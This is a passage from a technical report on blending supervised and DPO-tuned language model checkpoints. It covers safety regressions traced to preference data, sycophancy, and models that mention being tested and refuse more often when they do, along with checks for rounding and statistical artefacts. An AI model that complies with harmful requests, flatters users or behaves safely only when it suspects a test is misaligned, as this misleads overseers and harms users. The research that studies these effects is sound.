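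Kiss and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed. Out of 10,000 test images, a typical blend gave a different answer from its nearer parent on about 120, and on 111 of those it switched to that parent's second choice. About 60 changes corrected an error and 40 introduced one. The three-token example also depended on the correct answer being in second place, although there it was second in both parents.

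Averaging the outputs of two fully trained classifiers raised accuracy by about 0.8 points over the parents, compared with about 0.2 points for averaging their weights. A peak can therefore occur without weight blending, which in this case gave only part of the benefit of combining two models.

### Bends and small dips without preference training

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, applying a tenth of the weight change from supervised training gives a text classifier, which picks one of several listed options, 31% of the full gain in accuracy. Applying half gives it 85%. At that midpoint, accuracy is 6.9 points above a straight line between the endpoints (95% interval 5.1 to 8.5).

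The way accuracy is counted can produce such a bend (derived here). The model gets a question right as soon as the correct option scores higher than the others, and raising its score further doesn't change accuracy. If most questions switch from wrong to right early on the path, accuracy rises quickly and then flattens, even if every score changes at a constant rate.

Scores dip slightly along one path between two fine-tuned versions. The two versions had the same starting point and training data but different random seeds, and both scored 92.6%. The blend at $\alpha=0.1$ scored 91.9%, or five fewer correct answers out of 743. The interval for the dip is 0.1 to 1.5 points, but the researchers chose the lowest of nine blends, which exaggerates the dip.

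*Altair-Nidhogg* also reports a much larger "barrier" of 6.8 points on the path from this classifier to a version trained to cope with misleading option names. Like the loss barrier, it is the gap between the worst blend and the parents' average. The parents score about 33% and 82% on this skill, so the worst blend scores about 51% (derived here), well above the weaker parent.

Writing style changes even more smoothly. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) is an earlier version of the work on domain fine-tunes mentioned at the start. They used LoRA to train pairs of Llama 2 7B models on opposite styles, such as formal and informal text. The pairs covered simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each blend, the researchers had the model continue 1,000 story prompts three times and used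 classifiers to score the style.

Every style score rose smoothly between the two parents. The rise was nearly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, and levelled off near one or both ends for sentiment and humour. The blends predicted ordinary text about as well as their parents, and sometimes better than both. Extrapolation stayed predictable up to about $\alpha=2$ and down to about $\alpha=-1$. Outside that range, style scores moved erratically and the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

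### Patterns with and without preference training

The table compares results for $0<\alpha<1$ by type of pair. The last column uses the experiments with clean SFT and DPO pairs from the two previous sections.

| Pattern | No preference training | Released models | SFT checkpoint and its DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak above both parents | Mathematics scores between SFT checkpoints; small gains in image classifiers | MMLU-Pro for Gemma 3 | One MT-Bench score; probably Reddit summaries |
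| Dip below both parents | 0.7 points between two runs of a classifier | IFEval for Qwen3 | None |
| Abrupt change | None | Explicit reasoning in Qwen3 | None |
| Behaviour that neither parent shows | None | Long reasoning with the wrong closing marker | One answer that condemned a crime but helped with it |

Peaks are a general effect of interpolation, and small dips probably are too. The abrupt changes between parents come from released models with complicated histories, not from the clean DPO pairs. Their absence from the supervised cases is weak evidence, because those studies mostly measured average scores, which can hide a new behaviour in individual answers. They also blended models that behave similarly, whereas the Qwen3 parents almost always answer in opposite ways.

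The large benefit of extrapolating a short DPO run, where the best $\alpha$ was as high as 9, comes closest to a pattern seen only with preference-tuned models. Extrapolating supervised training has produced only modest gains. One version of the *Altair-Nidhogg* classifier, trained to ignore misleading instructions hidden in a text, reached 111% of its original improvement at $\alpha=1.5$, with an interval of 100% to 150%. Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT checkpoint usually failed, but that step moves the weights much further than a DPO step. A fair comparison would extrapolate an SFT run that moved the weights no further than the short DPO run did.

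## Side effects traced to DPO data and settings

A preference-tuned model can have faults of its own, and blending carries them along with its strengths. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, rewrite the optimum formula in a way that shows why. If the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature that raters happen to favour, the optimal model multiplies the reference probability by one factor per feature:

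$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $c_i$ is high when the answer shows feature $i$. A whole-answer blend at $\alpha$ changes every exponent from $1/\beta$ to $\alpha/\beta$ (derived here), so it can't keep the helpfulness and drop an accidental habit. Above $\alpha=1$, it exaggerates both. Someone who has compared the two parent models only on standard benchmarks may then first notice the habit in the blend and mistake it for an effect of blending.

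### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, shows a well-documented behaviour of this kind. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared its SFT checkpoint with the DPO model trained from it. The study used 120 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, each combining a harmful request with a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as "no more than 50 words", and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was harmful, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

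The SFT checkpoint almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without the formatting instruction. The DPO model also refused most of the plain requests, but it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when the instruction was added. The rate was about 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Ordinary safety tests miss this because they rarely add formatting instructions to harmful requests.

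These two checkpoints differ only in DPO training, so DPO caused the change. Suppose the SFT checkpoint complies 0.1% of the time, every prompt behaves like the average one, and a single choice near the start decides whether the model complies. A logit blend would then comply 0.9% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$, 24% at $\alpha=1.3$ and 87% at $\alpha=2$ (derived here). Real prompts vary, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how mild extrapolation could make a modest fault look like a collapse of safety. No follow-up appears to have blended these checkpoints. The closest work is Goodfire's amplification of OLMo 2 1B, which used reinforcement learning checkpoints.

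### Tracing the habit to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the cause in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. They generated 150 new prompts on which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO model sometimes complied. They ran both models' answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer. They then subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's and averaged the differences over the prompts to get one vector for the behaviour. When they added twice this vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations, the checkpoint complied with 29% of harmful requests that had a formatting instruction. Its compliance with harmful requests that had no such instruction hardly changed.

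The researchers computed a vector for each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the same way, by subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's. They then ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the direction of the behaviour. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. In Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the five highest-ranked pairs contain requests for crude comedy, sexual stories or a mocking poem. OLMo 2's developers had sampled answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, so answers that followed detailed instructions may have received higher grades than refusals that ignored them.

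To test whether these pairs were responsible, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers (%) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | – |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86 | 62.5 |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67 | 12.6 |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66 | 78.2 |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96 | 35.0 |
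| Remove four source models, chosen by the same ranking | 2.33 | 69.5 |
| Remove four source models, chosen by a variant ranking | 1.17 | 84.7 |

The variant ranking scores each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors instead of by their average.

Swapping random labels already removes about a third of the behaviour, so finding the right pairs accounts for only part of the 78% reduction. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, which suggests that retraining alone can move the rate by about a percentage point. The drop to 2.86% is much larger than that, but retraining alone could explain the lead over the closest alternative. With 30,000 pairs removed, a ranking by an AI judge of toxicity gave a rate of 3.61%, and a ranking based on the gradients of the DPO loss gave 5.78%.

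Filtering also preserved the gain in mathematics. DPO had raised the GSM8K score from 53.8% to 72.5%, and the model trained on filtered data scored 72.9%. Blending the original DPO model back towards the SFT checkpoint would reduce harmful compliance too, but it would probably lose some of that gain.

### Weaker safeguards in later models

Ai2's next family, OLMo 3, has similar faults. Xiao and Aranguri found a group of harmful role-play prompts on which the 7B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the direct-answering and the reasoning branch of OLMo 3 7B. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the rate in the direct-answering branch was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% for the SFT checkpoint and 3.9% for the final model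 after reinforcement learning. Anyone who blends only the base and final models sees a large safety gain between them, but cannot tell from those two models that DPO reduced safety along the way.

The preference data can produce the same effect in a different model. Bhalla and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the open dataset used to train OLMo 3, and the model became more willing to answer unsafe requests. Before training, they measured which internal features were more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones. These measurements predicted the changes in the model's own answers with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Ai2 (2026) accepts that part of the safety loss came from pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request.

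Some side effects were too narrow for ordinary tests to catch. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a model that, after DPO, added more links to its answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. The model also began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions, though its overall sycophancy hardly changed. Changes to the data or training only partly removed either behaviour. Extrapolation could make both common enough to notice, and they would look like behaviour that neither parent model shows.

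### When no group of pairs is to blame

This kind of tracing has not worked well for sycophancy in OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then objected to the answer in one of 11 ways. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO model did so 32% of the time. Yet the DPO data contains no clear examples of this behaviour, and using Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing 30,000 pairs with a probe built for sycophancy reduced it only slightly.

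Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 DPO models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

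The mathematics gives a reason. If one model $C$ writes all the preferred answers and another model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, as Blank and colleagues point out. Putting this into the optimum formula gives (derived here)

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This has the same form as logit amplification, except that the difference comes from two outside models and acts on whole answers. An ordinary DPO run can therefore exaggerate a difference between models much as extrapolation does, even before any blending. The rejected answers are essential to this. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the rise in sycophancy, while six other preference methods produced at least as large a rise as DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports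 a similar contrast for ability, with supervised training on the preferred answers lowering benchmark scores and DPO on the pairs raising them.

### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that the conversation may be a test. In OLMo 3.1 32B Think, such remarks were common at the SFT checkpoint, much rarer after DPO, and more common again after reinforcement learning. The pattern held on all five sets of safety prompts tested.

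DPO lowers the rate at which the model mentions testing, even though the preference data seems to favour such remarks. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets for the 7B model, 21% of the SFT answers mention testing, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. One explanation is that DPO lowers the rate because even the preferred answers mention testing less often than the SFT answers.

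That explanation is incomplete, because the DPO loss compares the two answers in a pair and takes no account of the SFT data. As a simplified model, suppose that mentioning a test is the only feature that matters, and that it occurs independently in preferred answers with probability $p_w$ and in rejected answers with probability $p_l$. If the reference model mentions testing at rate $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the rate $q$ that minimises the loss satisfies

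$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-q_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\frac{p_w\,(1-p_l)}{p_l\,(1-p_w)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With rates of 8% and 1.6%, the fraction in brackets is 5.3. The odds of mentioning a test should therefore rise at every $\beta$, no matter how common such remarks were in the SFT data. The same reasoning correctly predicts the direction of the change in sycophancy.

The fall must come from something the simplified model leaves out. Remarks about testing may appear alongside other features that DPO discourages, or the effect may differ between prompts. Likelihood displacement could also contribute by moving probability away from both answers in a pair. The result may not carry over to other models, since Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised well-known evaluation datasets more often after DPO on Dolci.

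Models refuse harmful requests more often when their output mentions a test, which is a practical problem for blending. If extrapolating the OLMo 3.1 DPO model made such mentions even rarer, its safety scores could fall for that reason alone.

### Abrupt changes when β varies

Training settings can cause side effects too. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5, at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Every run started from a base model with no SFT, which isolates DPO but departs from the usual practice of running it after SFT. Pollanen calls a higher $\beta$ more "alignment pressure", although it normally means a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model.

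The tests compare the log-probability of a right answer with that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer. There are only three logic questions and four formatting questions. The table gives some results for Mistral. The last column is the preference margin, which measures how strongly the trained model separates preferred from rejected answers.

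| β | Logic | Formatting | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | 4.5 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

Pollanen describes the positive logic scores near $\beta=0.01$ as a narrow pocket with sharp edges, but the edges are doubtful. Five runs at $\beta=0.006$ that differed only in random seed had a logic variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance could explain the changes of sign between $\beta=0.008$ and $\beta=0.015$ (derived here). The broader rise, from about −0.4 at either end to around zero in the middle, and the drop in formatting between the two lowest values of $\beta$ are harder to dismiss. The formatting drop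 is by far the largest jump in the table, though it rests on a single run at each value.

The other two families behaved differently. Qwen's scores changed smoothly, and LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative throughout. DPO therefore does not always produce abrupt changes, even with the same training recipe.

### Margins that rise while ability falls

For LLaMA-2, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of $\beta$, so picking the model with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst at logic. *Capability Traps in DPO* reports the same pattern for one of three open models. This correlation does not establish that raising the margin lowers the logic score, because $\beta$ changes both, and the margin as usually computed includes $\beta$ as a factor (derived here).

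Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, avoids that problem by keeping $\beta$ fixed. The study followed eight DPO runs on Qwen3.5-4B from one SFT checkpoint as the margin grew. The loss included an SFT term, which kept the preferred answers about as likely as before, so more than 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from financial documents, 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and 30 points at assigning requests to one of five labels. Most of the 30-point drop came early, while the margin grew from 1 to 3, and malformed answers temporarily became more common. If a blend retraced the training path, that rise could appear as a dip in performance between the parents.

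The margin can also grow without any visible effect. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model learned to rank refusals above compliant answers almost perfectly on its training pairs, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The loss scores complete answers that the model did not write, but whether the model refuses depends on the first few words it generates.

### Dependence on training order

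Pollanen also trained Mistral to the same final $\beta$ by two routes, with five seeds each. The first route was 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, and the second was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second gave worse results, with an average logic score of −0.12, compared with +0.29 for the first, and a formatting score of −1.02, compared with −0.76. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the path as well as the final setting.

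The second route was also twice as long. Without a model trained for 400 steps at 0.01, the experiment can't separate the effect of the higher $\beta$ from that of extra training. Pipano and colleagues found that repeated epochs of DPO can do damage by themselves. *Capability Traps in DPO* likewise reports that a short period of aggressive training damaged arithmetic and formatting, and that the damage persisted after the training became less aggressive.

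### Retraining can jump where a blend cannot

By the equivalence between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, retraining at $\beta=0.009$ instead of 0.008 should match blending the base model with the 0.008 model at $\alpha\approx0.89$. In Pollanen's sweep, that change in $\beta$ took Mistral's logic score from +0.16 to −0.06. A logit blend changes much more predictably. If the right and wrong answers are single tokens, the normalising term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, so the score is exactly linear in $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.89$, it would be 89% of the way from the base model's score to the tuned model's (derived here). As $\alpha$ increases, the score could cross zero at most once, switching the model's choice between the two answers. With longer answers, the score can curve, but it still changes continuously.

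Retraining has no such guarantee. Each new run can change the weights differently, and at some settings even a different random seed leads to a noticeably different model. A blend uses only one finished run, so jumps in a $\beta$ sweep are no reason to expect jumps in a blend. A sweep need not produce jumps, since Liu and colleagues' retrained models performed much like their blends.

Pollanen and Yuan, like the researchers who studied the OLMo models, compared saved checkpoints or retrained models rather than blending them. No follow-up to the $\beta$ sweeps appears to have blended the resulting models. Blending Mistral's base model with the model trained at $\beta=0.008$ would directly test where the jump in the logic score comes from. If the score changed smoothly along the blend, that would point to the training runs.

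## Tests that separate a real effect from an error

A peak, dip or jump in a blend can come from a mismatched prompt format, rounding, chance or a real property of the two models. It makes sense to test for these causes in that order, because the first checks take minutes and the last may need another DPO run. Many of the tests below have been used in published work. Those marked "proposed here" follow from the mathematics of blending or from results in neighbouring fields, and no published work seems to have applied them to blends of an SFT checkpoint and the DPO model trained from it.

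### Endpoints, templates and stop tokens

The first test is to run the blending code at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$. The weights should match the original checkpoints bit for bit, and greedy decoding should produce the same text. If either check fails, results from the blends in between can't be trusted yet. *Altair-Nidhogg* runs merged and original models through the same evaluation code, and builds one 50/50 average by two routes to see how much the results vary when the blend stays the same. The two builds agreed on every test item. A check like this might have explained the suspicious jumps between $\alpha=0.9$ and the released chat models in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

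Copying the parents' scores from a leaderboard is risky because differences in how a model is run can change its answers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two common ways of computing attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods agree to within 0.0001 in every logit, but in a common 16-bit format they don't. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

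For logit blends, the floor on a fixed text's probability also gives a strict test of the code (proposed here). The test computes the log-probabilities of a hundred fixed answers under both parents and a blend between them. If any answer is less likely under the blend than under both parents, by more than rounding error, the code is wrong or the models are receiving different tokens. Mismatched tokens are easy to miss when blending a base model with a chat model, because chat releases often add tokens that mark conversation turns, which the base model may lack or may never have trained on.

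Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, show how a chat template can distort a result. They interpolated the weights of Llama 2 7B between the base model and the chat release. The chat release was trained with SFT as well as RLHF, so these blends can't isolate the effect of preference training. They gave each blend 80 harmful requests, once as plain text and once in the chat template, which includes a system prompt, and used a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals. With the template, the base model answered some requests by repeating the system prompt, and the keyword detector counted the repeated words as a refusal.

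The same mistake could create a false dip (proposed here). Suppose the blends stop repeating the system prompt at $\alpha=0.2$ but don't start refusing until $\alpha=0.4$. Between those values, the measured refusal rate would fall below both parents' rates, although real refusals never decreased. Peng and colleagues report no such dip. Running both templates, as they did, or reading twenty answers at each setting reveals the problem.

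A base model usually ends a text with one stop token and a chat model ends its turn with another, so a blend may produce either. If the code recognises only one, some blends will keep generating until they reach the length limit, and a judge may then score the extra text. The remedy is to accept both stop tokens and report how many answers reach the limit at each $\alpha$.

### Rounding

Developers usually release checkpoints in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size. Near 0.01, for example, bf16 can hold 0.01001 or 0.01007 but nothing in between. If a weight is 0.01001 in an SFT checkpoint and 0.01007 in its DPO successor, the blended weight at $\alpha=0.4$ should be 0.01003. Saving it in bf16 rounds it to 0.01001, and at $\alpha=0.6$ the saved value is 0.01007.

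The table shows how many steps a weight moves from its SFT value when the blend is saved in bf16 (derived here).

| Difference between the checkpoints | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.4 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

At exactly $\alpha=0.5$, a weight whose SFT and DPO values are one step apart falls halfway between them. Standard rounding sends ties to the value whose last binary digit is even, so about half of these weights take the SFT value and half the DPO value. If every changed weight differed by one step, saving eleven blends from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ would produce only three different models: the SFT checkpoint up to 0.4, a mix of the two at 0.5, and the DPO model from 0.6. Any score on which the two checkpoints differ would seem to jump in the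 middle.

Extrapolation also has a threshold, at $\alpha=1.5$. One-step weights keep their DPO values up to that point and then move a whole extra step, so a model saved at $\alpha=1.6$ has the $\alpha=2$ values for those weights. The most abrupt result of Zheng and colleagues, the fall in reward between $\alpha=1.5$ and $\alpha=1.6$, occurs at this threshold. This may be a coincidence, and any rounding effect depends on how they stored the models, but rebuilding those two blends in 32 bits would show whether rounding contributed.

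DPO changes are often small enough for this to matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints and found that DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. They counted any change up to $10^{-5}$ as no change. With a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the figures fell to 76.0% and 87.6%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing between bf16 values grows with the size of the weight. They use a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical.

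*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) gives good evidence that rounding for storage can produce these unchanged weights. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B from its SFT checkpoint, keeping the weights in 32-bit precision during training. Rounding the two finished models to bf16 left 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights identical to the SFT checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the released DPO model. DPO seems to have moved many of these weights by less than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, so rounding erased the change.

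There seem to be no published counts of how many steps weights move under DPO, but the share of unchanged weights allows an estimate. If 76% of weights round back to their original values and the changes, measured in steps, are normally distributed, nearly all the other weights moved by exactly one step. If the weights and the changes instead follow independent normal distributions, about two-thirds of the others did (derived here). Either way, a bf16 blend of such a pair is likely to have a false jump near $\alpha=0.5$. The risk is smaller between a base model and its SFT checkpoint, because SFT left only 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged in the models Zhu and colleagues examined. The risk is greatest for checkpoints saved close together in one run. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that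 about 99% of bf16 weights stay the same from one reinforcement learning training step to the next.

Zephyr is harder to classify. Mukherjee and colleagues report that DPO left only 7.7% of its weights unchanged. If the other 92% moved by more than $10^{-5}$, the root-mean-square change would be at least $0.96\times10^{-5}$, but Zheng and colleagues' normalised norm is $0.63\times10^{-5}$ (derived here). The two papers probably compared different pairs of checkpoints. Anyone blending a Zephyr pair would do better to count the steps directly.

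### Comparing 16-bit and 32-bit blends

The test for rounding is to convert both checkpoints to 32 bits, blend them at that precision and run the result without converting it back. Converting a bf16 checkpoint to 32 bits doesn't change its values. Rounding caused a jump if the jump becomes a gentle slope in this test, but not if the curve stays the same. Inference software may convert weights to 16 bits when it loads them, which would undo the test without warning.

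Some researchers who merge models already avoid bf16. *Altair-Nidhogg* builds every merge in 32 bits. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, combine two reinforcement-learned versions of Olmo 3 7B and store the result in 32 bits because bf16 measurably distorts it. They warn that changing the format alone can shift a model's accuracy. The parents should therefore be scored in the same format as the blends. In their main comparison, however, Yang and colleagues ran the merged model in float16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and its parents in bf16.

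*Sol-H3* (2026) reports a direct comparison, though in a video generator. Merging a small update into bf16 weights changed one prediction by 35% relative to the unmerged model. Keeping the merged weights in 32 bits reduced the difference to 6%.

LoRA training can produce a different false threshold. The added weights are separate until someone merges them into the model, and rounding during the merge can erase much of a small update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model with LoRA, without DPO. Merging in bf16 kept only 34% of the update's norm and changed its direction, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to the original update. Early in training, when the update was smaller, merging kept only 7%. A blend with a LoRA-trained DPO model could therefore stay almost identical to the SFT checkpoint at low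 $\alpha$, where rounding erases the scaled-down update, and start changing only at higher $\alpha$ (derived here).

The 32-bit version is not always the right reference. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, saved the 32-bit weights from a reinforcement learning run that had used a bf16 copy to generate its answers. On the programming test HumanEval+, these weights scored 58.5% when exported to bf16 and 16.5% when exported to float16. Float16, the finer format, preserved small accumulated changes that the model had never used while generating answers in training. This matters when one endpoint is a 32-bit training checkpoint, but not when both are released bf16 files.

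Blending code can also introduce errors by rounding partway through. If it rounds the products to bf16 before adding them, a weight of 1.7109375 blended with itself at $\alpha=0.3$ comes out as 1.703125, one bf16 step too low (derived here). Blending a checkpoint with itself is a quick way to find such errors, since the result should be identical to the original.

When 32-bit weights don't fit in memory, Gao and Gao's stochastic rounding is a possible substitute (this report's suggestion). It rounds a value up with a probability equal to its fractional distance from the lower step to the upper one, so at $\alpha=0.3$ about 30% of the weights that differ by one step between the two models would move. This keeps the average change correct but adds noise, so it is best to build several copies of the blend.

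### Chance and the choice of α

On 500 prompts with a 50% success rate, a score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If nine blends were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 3.3 points better than it is. Real blends are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the bias would be about 1.5 points (derived here), which is as large as several of the peaks in the literature.

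Hu and colleagues' linear blends of Gemma 3 27B score 51.44%, 51.55% and 51.59% on MMLU-Pro at $\alpha=0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5. These differences are well below the standard error of about 0.45 points, so naming 0.5 as the best setting would be arbitrary, even though the broad peak is real.

Choosing $\alpha$ on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another avoids selection bias, and the same applies to the lowest point of a dip. *Altair-Nidhogg* compares several settings of one merging method and states that it picked the best one using the test items, so readers know to discount that setting's score.

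Comparing models prompt by prompt gives much narrower intervals than comparing their averages, as both *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend. For the straight-line prediction, let $m_i(\alpha)$ be the score on prompt $i$ and compute

$$d_i=m_i(\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\,m_i(0)-\alpha\,m_i(1)$$

The average of $d_i$ is the departure from the line, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by the square root of the number of prompts. *Altair-Nidhogg* gets its intervals by resampling the items, which serves the same purpose.

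Suppose the parents and the halfway blend all get the same result on 80% of 500 prompts. On the rest, exactly one parent succeeds, each parent equally often, and the blend succeeds on 60% of the prompts in each group. The blend is then 2.0 points above the straight line between the parents' scores, with a standard error of 1.0. Treating the three scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.7 if the parents score 50%. To claim a peak, rather than just a departure from the line, a researcher needs paired confidence intervals above zero for the blend's lead over each parent. Here that lead is also 2.0 points, but its standard error is 1.4, so these results don't establish that the blend beats either parent (derived here).

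Answers to the same prompt are related, so sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts gives fewer than 5,000 independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles related items by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also compares a model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Tests of blends need such a threshold too, because they can support a finding of "no peak" only if the confidence interval excludes every peak large enough to matter.

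Earlier work uses positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that a good test should detect. One control for blends, proposed here, is to train two copies of a model to refuse equally often but in different words. A logit blend of the two should refuse less often than either copy, and an evaluation that misses this drop is not sensitive enough.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, retraining one of four merged classifiers with a different random seed changed the average share of the gains the merge kept by up to 8 percentage points. A peak found in a single DPO run may not appear in other runs.

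### Comparing blending methods and paths

Once an effect has passed these checks, the easiest way to test its cause is to blend the same two models by weights and by logits. If the logit blend also shows the peak or dip, combining the two models' predictions is enough to produce it. If only the weight blend shows it, the cause is probably the network's curvature along the path between the two sets of weights. Rofin and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, have published such comparisons, but not to diagnose an anomaly.

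The next test is to blend the base model with the SFT checkpoint. If an effect appears there but not between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model, it can't come from DPO. This is the most useful test for an effect found between a base model and a finished chat model, because SFT usually moves the weights much further than DPO does.

Measurements along the path, a test proposed here, can then narrow down the mechanism. They should be closely spaced around the anomaly and extend past $\alpha=1$ if it occurs there.

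| Measurement | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred and rejected answers | Both fall, and keep falling above $\alpha=1$ | Likelihood displacement, especially if pairs with high CHES scores fall furthest |
| Entropy, the spread of next-token probabilities | Falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises | Squeezing |
| Entropy | Rises sharply where quality drops | The text is breaking down |
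| Answer length | Changes where the score changes | A judge's preference for length, or a failure to stop |
| Opening words of each kind of answer | The parents use different words for the same behaviour | Blending has split that behaviour between wordings |

The log-probabilities should cover both answers that DPO trained on and answers it did not, because a fall only on the training pairs is weak evidence of what users will see.

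### Control directions

Another test is whether random changes to the weights have the same effect. Kiss and colleagues used random directions of equal length as controls for their image classifiers. Peng and colleagues applied random changes to several chat models, which kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance from the original weights and then lost nearly all their safety at once. An abrupt loss of refusals along a DPO path may therefore not be specific to DPO. Small random changes also made many jailbreak prompts stop working, because the attackers had tuned those prompts to the exact original weights. A blend that resists old jailbreaks may therefore be no safer against new ones than the models it combines.

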